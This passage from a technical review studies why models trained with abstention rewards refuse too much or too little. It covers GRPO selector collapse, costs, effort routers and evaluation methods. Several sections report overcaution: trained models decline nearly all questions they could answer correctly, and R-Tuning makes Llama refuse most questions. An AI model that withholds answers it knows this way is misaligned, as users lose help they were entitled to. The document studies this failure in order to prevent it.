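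During the collapse, the average training reward rises from below zero toward zero, and the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time. A developer who watched only the average reward would see steady improvement. In theory, the selector can recover by slowly learning to separate good questions from bad ones, but it learns from answers, and by then it gives very few.

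### How a lone answer erases the penalty

GRPO adds another problem once a model almost always abstains, because a group of eight then contains at most one answer. Suppose λ = 4. If the lone answer is right, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, and the answer's advantage is √7. If it is wrong, the rewards are one −4 and seven 0s. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is √7/2, so the advantage is −3.5 / (√7/2) = −√7. A penalty of 9 also gives −√7. The average advantage of a lone answer is therefore

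p × √7 − (1 − p) × √7 = (2p − 1) × √7

This is positive whenever p is above 1/2. The developer set an answer threshold of 0.8, but training encourages answers with a 60% chance of being right, as it would if the penalty were 1. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the large penalty for being wrong here, whereas in the flour example it exaggerated a small reward for abstaining.

When the model answers these questions more than about once per group, training favors abstaining again. A question with a 60% chance of being answered correctly can therefore settle at roughly one answer per group, so the group size, rather than the penalty, determines how often the model answers it. Che and colleagues confirmed by calculation, and by training a four-parameter selector, that the penalty is erased, but they did not confirm it by training a whole language model.

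Some training systems discard groups in which all replies have the same reward and sample new ones. This doesn't repair the collapse. The discarded groups had no effect on the choice, so the expected change from the reward per generated reply stays the same. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation removes the lone-answer effect, but not the shared factor a(1 − a).

### A model that stops answering what it knows

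Che and colleagues then trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions, with a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers, which set the answer threshold at about 0.82. On 80% of the training questions, the model was right 15% to 35% of the time, and on the other 20% it was right at least 90% of the time. The first token of each reply had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, and a refusal ended the reply. The training method compared each reply's reward with the average reward of the others but didn't divide by the standard deviation, so the lone-answer effect could not have caused any collapse.

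The researchers tracked 500 high-accuracy questions held out of training. In all three runs, the median probability of answering these fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates, and to at most 0.00002 by update 8,000. To check whether the model had lost the knowledge, they forced it to answer, sampling 256 answers to each question at several points in training. Between 94% and 97% of the answers were right throughout. At this penalty, answering a question with a 95% chance of being right earns 0.725 points on average, and the model was giving up almost all of those points.

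Control runs showed that the reward signal for the hard questions caused the collapse. When Che and colleagues removed that signal but kept the KL penalty and the same random numbers, the median stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. They also measured the size of the gradients, which is how strongly the reward and the KL penalty each pushed on the model's parameters. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward's gradient was 0 and the KL penalty's was below 0.0000000002. In the control, the reward's gradient at the same point was 108.

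Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed, but it recovered late in training. In the only run at this size, the median probability of answering started at about 0.56, fell to near 0.0001 within ten updates and stayed there for roughly 6,000 more. Stopping after a few thousand updates would have left a model that refused nearly everything. The median then rose to 1.0 between updates 6,310 and 7,943, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still declined many questions it could have answered correctly. In the control run, the median rose to 0.93 within the first ten updates.

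### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues recommend having the model always answer and applying the threshold afterward. They trained the same models on the same questions with a combined reward for right answers and honest confidence, giving right answers a weight of 2. Because the model always answers, every reply provides evidence about whether it was right, and the probability of answering cannot shrink to zero.

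On the questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model knew well, coverage at the 0.82 threshold rose from 47% to 78–81% across three runs. Accuracy in these runs rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier penalty fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier penalty of 0.05.

The smaller model's system still withheld about a fifth of the answers it should have given. Its confidence came from a linear probe of the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and Che and colleagues didn't test confidence that the model writes itself. The result may not carry over to written confidence, because Kumaran found that stated confidence follows commitment more than correctness. The reward also has to keep changing across the whole range of confidence. In a simulation, a reward that was flat below the threshold made the results worse,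 even though the software would decline a question whether its confidence was 0.2 or 0.6.

### When to expect a collapse

The proof requires that answering every training question loses points on average, that the questions share a limited internal signal, and that abstaining is a separate action. Che and colleagues chose their training questions to meet the first condition. The live tests used one family of models, short factual questions and a forced choice at the first token. They didn't test refusals in the model's own words, although Gao and colleagues saw a collapse with such refusals.

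Results from other groups fit the first condition fairly well. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on multiple-choice medical questions, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for abstaining. Under these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p, the probability of being right, is above (1 + r)/2. Before this training, and with no option to abstain, Granite-3.3-2B answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-4B answered 67.5% correctly.

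| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstentions jumped as soon as the threshold passed its average accuracy. Qwen's accuracy was above every threshold, and it kept answering most questions. The test had only about 100 questions, but the jump is too large to be chance. When the reward for abstaining was 0.3, Granite abstained on every question. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, since it scored 0.3 points per question, while the original model would have scored −0.06 by answering everything.

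On open-ended mathematics, Granite instead abstained too rarely. The original model answered "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time, even when the instructions allowed it, and reinforcement learning alone, with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, didn't teach it to abstain. Jha and colleagues attribute this to a lack of abstentions to learn from. Supervised training with "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30% of the questions fixed that. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the model abstained on 39% of the problems, but its accuracy was 35%, compared with 46% for the original model.

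The search agent that refused everything for a reward of 0.05 is harder to explain this way. Its answer threshold was 0.05, so the first condition would hold only if the agent initially answered fewer than 5% of questions correctly.

TruthRL reduced errors without collapsing, which is compatible with the theorem. Its penalty for a wrong answer is 1, so its answer threshold is already 1/2 and the lone-answer effect can't change it. Answering also loses points on average only if the model is right less than half the time, and Che and colleagues suggest that carefully chosen questions or retrieved documents could keep a model above that level. Gao and colleagues used the same reward on models that started below it, with Llama right on 41% of the questions it answered and Qwen on 34%. One Llama run reached total abstention, but the version in the table above abstained on only about half of the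 questions, so meeting the first condition doesn't guarantee a complete collapse.

A developer can check this condition before training by comparing the model's accuracy on the training questions with the answer threshold. Adding easier questions raises the average accuracy, but if the questions are too easy, the model can learn to almost never abstain. When Gao and colleagues used KARL to train Llama on questions that it already got right about 90% of the time, the model got 51.0% of the test questions wrong and abstained on 0.5%.

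## What the designs cost to train and run

The designs can be compared by how many labelled examples and how much training they need, how much computation they use per question, and how many right answers they withhold. A developer can avoid selector collapse by not training the model, but one design that needs no training uses more than ten times as much computation per question.

| Design | Labelled data | Training | Extra computation per question | Right answers lost |
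|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal token (8B Llama) | about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 borderline examples | one round of supervised training | one token | 13% of borderline requests |
| [IDK] token (Mistral-7B) | none | about 1 billion tokens of ordinary text | almost none | 0 to 15 per 100 questions |
| Thinkless (1.5B) | about 40,000 problems with answers | supervised training, then 600 reinforcement-learning steps on four H100 chips | one token, but shorter replies overall | up to 4 per 100 problems |
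| Trained confidence report (7B Qwen) | 20,000 questions with answers | reinforcement learning | a short analysis and a number | depends on the threshold |
| Belief-Augmented Generation | none | none | ten drafts and a second prompt | varies by model |
| Linear probe | hundreds to thousands of problems with graded answers | fitting one list of weights | almost none | depends on the threshold |

Some labels take more work to produce than others. A developer can reuse the refusal-token labels with another model, but training a probe requires graded answers from the model whose success it predicts. For the 6,000 training problems in one mathematics set, Lugoloobi and colleagues collected 5 answers per problem from GPT-OSS-20B and 50 from each smaller model, so they had to grade 30,000 answers from GPT-OSS-20B and 300,000 from each of the others. Software can grade mathematics answers at little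 cost, but a person would have to look up the correct answer to a question about the price of flour.

Setting a threshold also requires labelled questions. Jain and colleagues kept the computation low by running the model once per question and recording only which type token it would produce, without generating a reply or using another model to judge it. This makes it easy to try many thresholds, but it doesn't show whether a reply would match its token.

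In tests by Cohen and colleagues, [IDK] training lost no right answers on TriviaQA, 15 per 100 questions on PopQA, and between 1.5 and 7.5 per 100 on three sets of fill-in-the-blank facts. On every set, it removed at least three wrong answers for each right one it lost, so it was worthwhile if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses more than about 0.3.

### Adding a token or starting again

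The [IDK] training took 1,024 updates, each on 256 passages of 4,096 tokens, or about 1.07 billion tokens in total. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.07 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, would take roughly 30 hours to do this at 40% of its peak speed. Renting one for that long at $2 an hour would cost about $60.

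Training a model from scratch costs far more because the weights start out random, and the model has to learn language and facts before there is any knowledge for a selector to assess. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule, that would take one H100 about 500,000 hours and cost about $1 million. A new architecture would probably also need several trial runs. Cohen and colleagues call training a competitive model from scratch prohibitive, and their method also benefits from a trained model's rough estimates of which words are likely. Adding a new token reuses what the model has already learned, and a probe doesn't change the model at all.

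The cost of adding a token grows with the size of the model. If one billion training tokens were still enough, a model 100 times larger would cost about $6,000 to train this way. A leading developer could easily afford that, so the bigger obstacles are probably access to the model's weights and the risk of damaging its other abilities.

Reinforcement learning uses computation differently, because the model has to write its own training text one token at a time. In Thinkless, Fang and colleagues generated eight replies to each of 128 problems at every step, or 614,400 replies over 600 steps. If these averaged 2,000 tokens, the model wrote about 1.2 billion tokens. After training, its average reply on MATH-500 was 2,555 tokens, down from 5,675, so over about 400,000 similar problems it would save as many tokens as it wrote during reinforcement learning.

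### Ten drafts, longer thinking or a probe

Belief-Augmented Generation does all its extra computation at the time of use, and a second round after a clarifying question roughly doubles it. Baan and colleagues compare this with Qwen3's thinking mode, which in preliminary tests used seven times as many output tokens as answering directly and raised accuracy by only two points. Ten drafts use even more tokens, but a server can write them all at once, so the user may not wait as long.

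Asking the model for brief drafts made them up to ten times shorter without much loss of accuracy. But the shorter drafts often left out phrases such as "the FIFA World Cup was in", which show how the model interpreted the question. The model needs those phrases to tell a question gap from a knowledge gap, so shortening the drafts could make it worse at choosing between asking for clarification and abstaining.

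A probe that reads the answering model's own hidden states adds only a few thousand multiplications, because the model has to process the prompt anyway. A developer who can't see those states can use a separate small model instead. *Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026) uses a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as a "scout" to predict which of several other models will solve a problem and how long each reply will be. The scout only reads the prompt, which takes 19 to 28 milliseconds on one H100 and costs $0.006 to $0.015 per 1,000 questions.

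Whether the scout is nearly free depends on the price of the model it serves. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, it cost about a seventh as much as the cheapest model's answers. With an expensive model, it would be a tiny fraction of the bill.

### The cost of a million questions

GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, shows how far apart two designs can be. Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI*, gives its price in September 2026 as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The comparison below also assumes that:

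- each question is 100 tokens long, and each answer or draft is 300 tokens, including any hidden reasoning;
- the second prompt in Belief-Augmented Generation has 500 tokens of instructions, and the reply to it is 400 tokens long;
- the scout costs $10 per million questions;
- the system answers every question, with no discounts and no second round.

| | Ordinary answers | Scout, then answer | Ten drafts and a second prompt |
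|---|---|---|---|
| Astra input tokens per question | 100 | 100 | 4,600 |
| Astra output tokens per question | 300 | 300 | 3,400 |
| Cost of a million questions | $16,000 | $16,010 | $216,000 |

The drafts make the system 13.5 times as expensive as ordinary answering. If each draft were 30 tokens long, the total would fall to $54,000. That estimate is optimistic, because Astra's reasoning can't be switched off and even a short draft may involve a lot of it. Astra's batch service halves the price of both designs, but it is better suited to work that can wait than to live conversation.

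Actual costs would vary much more than these averages suggest. On one set of programming problems, Milios and Pal found that a single model's 90th-percentile reply length was 11 to 121 times its 10th-percentile length.

A selector that acts before the answer is written also saves the cost of generating answers that would be withheld. If the scout led the system to decline 26% of the questions, the total cost would fall to about $11,850, ignoring the cost of the short refusals. Filtering answers after they are written would still cost the full $16,000.

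Withholding right answers can cost more than the computation. Suppose the model would get 600,000 of the million questions right, and the system withholds a tenth of those answers. If a person then has to answer each of those questions at a cost of $2, that adds $120,000, compared with $10 for the scout. Drafts add $200,000, and even if a system with drafts withheld no right answers, it would save less than that unless it also caught more errors. Drafts therefore make sense mainly where wrong answers are very expensive.

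The choice of design also depends on how much access developers have to the model. Vaughan reports that developers can't get token probabilities from Astra, so they can't apply a threshold to them. They also can't add a token to a closed model or read its hidden states. They can only use drafts, the model's stated confidence or an outside scout.

### How results change with model size

Cohen and colleagues tested the [IDK] method on open Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on Mistral-7B. Recall, the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, rose steadily with size, while precision rose only slightly. Larger models also lost less of their original knowledge. Among the remaining failures they examined, the original model had answered correctly in 18.5% of cases for the smallest Pythia model, 13.5% for the largest and 9% for Mistral. Mistral belongs to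 a different model family, so not all of its difference from the Pythia models is due to size.

Recall collapsed in the two smallest models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, partly because they initially gave [IDK] a probability so small that the computer rounded it to zero. This produced enormous updates that disrupted the rest of the model. At the worst point, none of the 160-million-parameter model's predictions were correct. The models spread their probability over all tokens instead of favoring [IDK], so this wasn't selector collapse. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a better starting value for the new token might prevent this failure, so the result doesn't show that small models can't learn to abstain.

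On programming problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.91 for a 3-billion-parameter model that solved 14% of the problems, but only 0.67 to 0.71 for GPT-OSS-20B, which solved 77% to 79%. These models differ in more than size, but a selector that works well on a weak model may not work as well on a strong one.

Making the selector bigger doesn't seem to help much. Milios and Pal tried scouts with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the savings stopped growing at about 1.7 billion. The largest scout cost about seven times as much to run as the smallest.

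Researchers don't appear to have trained any of these selectors into a model close in size to today's leading models. The tests of refusal tokens, [IDK] and Thinkless used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Designs that leave the model unchanged have been tested on larger ones. Milios and Pal predicted whether models with up to 235 billion parameters would succeed, and Baan and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash, a 2025 model of undisclosed size. The *CONTRA* procedure worked with GPT-5.5 and other strong models of 2026, but it dealt with unclear programming tasks, not missing knowledge. Companies may have run larger tests without publishing them. The public results don't show whether the gains would hold at that scale, and the trends for [IDK] and probes point in opposite directions.

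### Refitting the selector when the model changes

Retraining a model can change what the numbers in its hidden states represent, so that a probe's old weights no longer fit. The correct labels also change, because the new version can answer some questions that the old one couldn't. Thresholds may need to change too, because a score of 0.8 from the new model may correspond to a different chance of being right.

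A developer who switches to a new model usually has to repeat the training for a trained token, with new labels if the old ones were based on the old model's mistakes. Belief-Augmented Generation needs no retraining, although the best instructions vary by model.

Updating a router takes less work with an outside scout because the scout's hidden states stay the same. To add a model, Milios and Pal start from the average of the scout's predictions for the other models and adjust it using graded answers from the new one. With 10 examples, the router cost 19% to 27% less than a router that assumed a typical reply length for each model, at the same accuracy, on four of five question sets. On the fifth, it cost about 10% less.

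Ten examples can show that a new model is generally better or wordier than the others, but not which facts it has learned. If the new model had memorized flour prices that no other model had learned, the scout would still predict failure on a question about them. Predicting confident errors about particular facts would probably take many more examples.

A change in the questions can also make refitting necessary. When Milios and Pal applied their router to seven new question sets without using any labels from them, it kept most of its saving on four. On one set with many unusual tasks, it cost 3.4% more than a simple router fitted to that set. The same open model can also differ in accuracy and reply length depending on which company hosts it.

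### Effort routers in deployed products

The best-known deployed selector chose how much reasoning to use. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* described a router that sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, based on the type of conversation, the difficulty, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on measured correctness, how often users preferred its responses, and when users switched models. The last two signals reflect what users like, so they could reward a quick, confident answer even if it was wrong.

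Fortune (2025) reported that after complaints about the launch, OpenAI fixed faults in the routing and brought back an older model for some paying users. OpenAI also added manual "Fast" and "Thinking" modes beside the automatic one, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on its $5 plan, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reported, citing WIRED. The more expensive plans kept it. A short summary, *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), says the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% but negatively affected the number of daily users because people preferred speed.

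OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* had already announced a plan to combine the router's functions in a single model. Fang and colleagues offer some support for this approach. They compared Thinkless with a router, a separate 7-billion-parameter model that judged each problem's difficulty. On the hardest competition problems, Thinkless solved 27.3% and used fewer tokens than the router, which solved 16.7%. On school mathematics, the router did slightly better and used fewer tokens. Thinkless also had extra training in solving problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making the choice inside the model.

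Current products divide the choice of how much to think between people and the model. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a slider that lets paying users set how much thought goes into a reply, and a "Think" button for free users. Developers using OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* can choose from five levels of effort. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that developers can set a general level for Claude, which then decides whether and how long to think about each request. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* states that this works better than giving the model a fixed budget of thinking tokens.

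Deciding how much to think is separate from deciding whether to answer. With λ = 4, the answer threshold is 0.8. If more thinking raises the chance of a right answer from 0.7 to 0.85, the system can answer with an expected score of 0.25 instead of abstaining for a score of 0, which may justify the extra tokens. If thinking raises the chance only from 0.02 to 0.04, as it might for the flour price, the system should abstain either way and the extra tokens are wasted. An effort router that sends the flour question to a stronger reasoning model may just get a wrong price with a more convincing argument for it.

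The two choices can still affect each other. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that effort also determines how many files the model reads, how much it checks and how far it works before consulting the user. At low effort, Claude tends to ask for more context instead of using tokens to work something out. This saves computation when the user has the answer, but it could also lead the model to ask about things it could have looked up.

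## What evidence would show that a design prevents confident errors

A developer needs to know whether a selector removes confident errors that a simpler system would let through. Few published tests can show this, although such errors are common.

### How often wrong answers come without a warning

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question both in full and without the detail that identified its subject. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two people graded the replies and noted whether each contained a hedge, such as "I think" or "might".

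The models did not hedge on 75.3% of their wrong answers. This share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super, an Nvidia model. The models hedged on the other 24.7% and on 11.1% of their right answers, so hedging separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. Withholding every hedged answer would have removed 17% of all answers and cut the share of answers that were wrong from about 44% to 40%.

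The "no hedge" category here includes plain statements and answers with words such as "likely". Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used emphatic wording such as "definitely", so the typical confident error is an ordinary false statement.

Leaving out the detail changed the outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Complete question | Detail left out |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
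| Clarifying question or refusal | 1.7% | 33.7% |

When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or refused to answer a third of the time, but they still gave nearly as many wrong answers as they did to complete questions. They hedged in 27.3% of those wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of the wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The models stated which subject they had assumed, or pointed out that something was missing, in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions.

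The error rates are somewhat too high because 14 questions referred to answer options the models never saw. Without those questions, 34.1% of answers to complete questions and 48.8% of answers to incomplete ones were wrong. Sadi and colleagues also ran the models with little or no reasoning. They had planned to ask each question several times but didn't, so their results don't show how many of the unhedged errors a model would have repeated.

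### Scores of the leading models

The best-known current test of whether models guess is *AA-Omniscience*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and a refusal scores zero, so λ = 1. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero when the test came out in November 2025.

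The company has since removed questions that had become too easy. On the new version, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The table compares it with three other models, using that page and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Some figures are approximations calculated from others. Scores are per 100 questions.

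| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 13% | 67 | 31 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% | 54 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% | 48 | −4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 | 40 |

Fable gives the most correct answers and has a clear lead when a wrong answer loses one point. When a wrong answer loses four, both Gemini models score higher than Fable. At a penalty of nine points, Argon would score well above the other three because it gives so few wrong answers.

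Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. The rate is 4% for Argon and about 57% for Fable. It's a poor guide on its own, because a model that knows almost nothing can keep it low by refusing to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. If it answered 5% of the questions correctly, that rate would mean it declined about 87%.

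An update can also change how often a model guesses without changing its score. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had the same net score as Claude Fable 5 on the older set of questions. The published rates imply that Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions. With λ = 4, its score would have fallen by 5.4 points.

These scores are for finished products and don't show what caused the results. A trained selector, a filter or a cautious style of training could each explain Argon's low error rate. The test also treats a refusal and a clarifying question alike.

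AbstentionBench, which researchers at Meta released in 2025, covers more of the reasons for not answering, including false premises and missing details. AbstentionBench found that extra training for reasoning tended to make models worse at abstaining.

### Error against coverage

Argon gives fewer wrong answers than Fable, but it also answers far fewer questions. To compare systems like these, researchers plot the error rate (the share of given answers that are wrong) against coverage (the share of questions answered). They start with a system that answers everything and attaches a confidence score to each answer. They then withhold answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and record the error rate and coverage at each step. As coverage falls, the error rate falls if the confidence scores are informative and stays level if they are random.

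Suppose system A answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. System B, a two-stage design, answers 500 of the same questions and gets 400 right. A developer then adds a simple confidence filter to system A and sets the threshold so that it also answers 500.

| System | Answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate | Total score, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 40% | −1,000 |
| B, two-stage | 500 | 400 | 100 | 20% | 0 |
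| A with a filter | 500 | 410 | 90 | 18% | +50 |

System B halved the error rate, but the filter on system A did slightly better at the same coverage, so B's first stage added nothing. The gap of ten answers could be due to chance, so it doesn't prove that the filter is better. B's result would have to be clearly below A's curve to show that its first stage helps.

One point on the curve isn't enough either, because System B might do better than the filter at 90% coverage and worse at 50%. The developer needs to know which does better at the coverage they plan to use. Designs with an adjustable threshold, such as refusal tokens, can produce a whole curve, but a design trained for one fixed penalty may need retraining for each point.

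Combining everything into one score can hide the comparison completely. Gao and colleagues rate methods by a reliability score, where T, U and F are the shares of questions that a system gets right, declines and gets wrong:

reliability = (1 − U)(1 − F) + U × T

Since T, U and F add up to 1, this simplifies to

reliability = T + U(1 − U)

The second term depends only on how often the system declines, and it is largest when the system declines half of the questions. A model that answers everything and gets 40% right scores 0.40. If it declined 30% of the questions at random, T would fall to 0.28, but the score would rise to 0.28 + 0.21 = 0.49, even though the remaining answers would be just as likely to be wrong. A higher reliability score therefore doesn't show that a selector declines the right questions.

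### A fair baseline

A convincing test would compare the two-stage design with a one-stage system at the same coverage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this, as did Davidov and colleagues, and Asaria and colleagues came close. Cohen and colleagues compared [IDK] training with simpler methods at nearly the same recall, and the model trained with [IDK] gave the fewest wrong answers. This is the best result of this kind for a special token.

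Other results leave open whether choosing a response type first prevents confident errors. Jain and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were right, and Baan and colleagues let each version of their system decline a different number of questions.

Gao and colleagues compared KARL with six other methods, each at its own coverage. They did not compare it with a filter on the version of Llama that they trained with right-or-wrong rewards. Without a filter, that model answers every question and gets 56.3% right. Per 100 questions, KARL gives 42.7 right answers and 16.7 wrong ones. To match that, the filter would have to withhold 62% of the model's wrong answers and no more than 24% of its right ones. This requires an AUROC of about 0.76, by the bell-curve conversion used earlier. Cheang and colleagues' probe reached about 0.8 on a similar Llama model, although on different questions, so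 a plain filter might do as well as KARL.

The baseline should also get the same amount of computation. Belief-Augmented Generation uses ten drafts, so an ordinary system could also generate ten answers, give the most common one, and treat the level of agreement as its confidence. If that works equally well, the benefit comes from the extra samples rather than the second prompt. Baan and colleagues' main comparison was with a single ordinary answer. Sun's document-search experiment has a similar problem, because the separate rule got a dedicated call to judge the passages, while the prompt-only model judged and chose in a single call.

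For trained designs, the budget includes training, because practice at answering can raise accuracy whether or not the model learns to abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues accounted for this by training their baseline on the same questions.

### Answers to the questions a system declined

In the example, a forced-answer test would make system B answer the 500 questions it declined. If it gets 200 of them right, it can answer as many questions correctly as system A (600), but its selector withheld 200 correct answers, so the developer would work on the selector. If it gets only 50 right, the selector was good at finding errors, but B can now answer only 450 questions correctly, so the developer would look for damage from training.

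Che and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this kind and found that their collapsed model could still correctly answer nearly all the questions it declined. Baan and colleagues could check the model's ordinary answers to the questions it declined, and the study that put a doubt token before or after the answer had the model write an answer every time. Systems that always answer and filter afterwards, such as Damani and colleagues' model trained to report its confidence, provide the data automatically.

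Refusal tokens would be easy to test because software can insert the "respond" token and let the model continue, but Jain and colleagues don't grade such answers in their published results. A model that has had little practice answering hard questions might do badly when forced to answer them, so researchers should sample several answers and compare them with the original model's.

### Errors that a model repeats

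A design can lower the error rate and still leave many confident errors. Suppose system A makes 400 errors, and when the model answers those questions again, it changes 250 of the answers and repeats the other 150. System B might make 100 errors, 10 of them unstable and 90 repeated. Declining half of the questions at random would have left about 75 repeated errors, so system B would be worse than chance at catching the errors that are hardest for users to notice.

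Researchers therefore need a separate count of the errors on which repeated samples agree. Sadeghi and Becker made such a count, and so did Kirin, but they tested signals and interventions rather than complete two-stage systems. Baan and colleagues came closest for a full design by reporting how often all ten drafts contained only one answer. Guo and colleagues counted errors as confident when they lacked markers of doubt, rather than when repeated answers agreed. The published results for refusal tokens, KARL and Sun's separate rules don't include a count based on agreement.

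The count should use samples from both the original model and the new one. Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in Althoubi's experiment, and other training could do the same. The new model could then repeat errors that were unstable in the original, and researchers would miss them if they tracked only the errors that the original model repeated.

Such tests also have to be large. If 5% of questions lead to a repeated error and a new design reduces this to 4%, researchers would need to test each system on nearly 7,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the change (with a 5% false-alarm rate). Testing both systems on the same questions can reduce the number needed. Many of the experiments on two-stage designs used between a few hundred and two thousand questions.

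### New subjects and new kinds of question

A selector can learn patterns specific to its training set instead of the limits of the model's knowledge. Gao and colleagues trained several methods on real search questions, tested them on other kinds of questions, and found failures in both directions. RLKF, one of the methods in the table, trains a model on preferences derived from how consistently it answers.

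| Model and test | Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, multiple-choice science | none | 81.7% | 0.3% | 18.0% |
| Llama, multiple-choice science | R-Tuning | 10.3% | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama, multiple-choice science | KARL | 80.0% | 9.1% | 10.9% |
| Qwen, trivia | none | 49.7% | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen, trivia | RLKF | 41.7% | 1.7% | 56.6% |

R-Tuning made Llama decline nearly every multiple-choice question, although the model had answered most of them correctly before training. After RLKF, Qwen abstained on 43.2% of questions of the kind used in training, but it answered nearly every trivia question and made far more errors on them than before. KARL did much better, reducing Llama's wrong answers on biomedical questions from 43.9% to 9.5% without reducing its right ones.

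Damani and colleagues also tested confidence reports on six unfamiliar datasets. Jain and colleagues checked for one side effect, needless refusals of ordinary trivia questions. Sun's scheduling test is the narrowest because all eight requests concern the same meeting.

A good test set should include famous subjects as well as obscure ones, since errors that look like knowledge are more common for the subjects people ask about most. It also helps to keep some questions private so that developers can't train on them. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on its public and private questions and found an average difference of 0.2 points, so publishing the public questions doesn't seem to have inflated the scores.

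### Asking, abstaining and the text that follows

A test of a system with several response types needs questions that call for each of them. Four kinds would cover the main cases:

- Complete questions that the model can answer, where it should answer.
- Complete questions that it can't answer, where it should abstain or defer.
- Ambiguous questions that it could answer once the user clarified them, where it should ask.
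- Ambiguous questions that it couldn't answer under any reading, where asking would waste the user's time.

If researchers count all non-answers together, a model that asks "Which market?" about the flour price gets the same credit as one that admits it doesn't know. Liu, Peng and colleagues, Ren, Wang and colleagues, and Baan and colleagues all tracked each type of response separately, and Matsnev scored whether agents asked at the right times. KARL and TruthRL don't offer clarification as a separate choice, so tests of these methods can't support claims about gaps in the question. Sadi and colleagues recommend treating clarification as a separate outcome, but they combined it with refusals in their main results.

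The text also has to match the chosen type, because a system can pick "abstain" and still state a price. To test this, one grader can classify the reply without seeing which type the selector picked, and another can check any factual claims in it. A reply that expresses doubt but suggests an answer should count as an answer if the user could believe the suggested answer after reading it.

Jain and colleagues directly measured how often the text didn't match the token, and Gao and colleagues looked for mixed replies. Fang and colleagues used a rougher check, reporting how the length of each style of reply changed during training. The faulty question writer in the scheduling test was visible in Sun's logs.

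### Several turns of conversation

A system that asks a clarifying question can still make an error on the next turn. For example, it might ask "Which match?" and then name the wrong winner once the user replies. A test that stops after the system's first response would not count that error, so systems that ask more questions would appear better.

Baan and colleagues allowed a second round and Sun allowed six turns, both with a language model playing the user. That is a reasonable start, but the simulated users had the missing details ready. Real people may not know which subtype of credit card they have, or may get tired of questions. Wu and Lim also included multi-turn tasks, but most tests of factual knowledge, including those of refusal tokens, [IDK] and KARL, use single questions.

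Tests over several turns should also include pressure from the user. A user told that the system doesn't know the price of flour may reply, "Just give me your best guess." The system can reasonably offer a rough range labeled as a guess. If it instead gives an exact price with no warning, its first-turn abstention did not prevent a confident error.

### Repeated runs and checked graders

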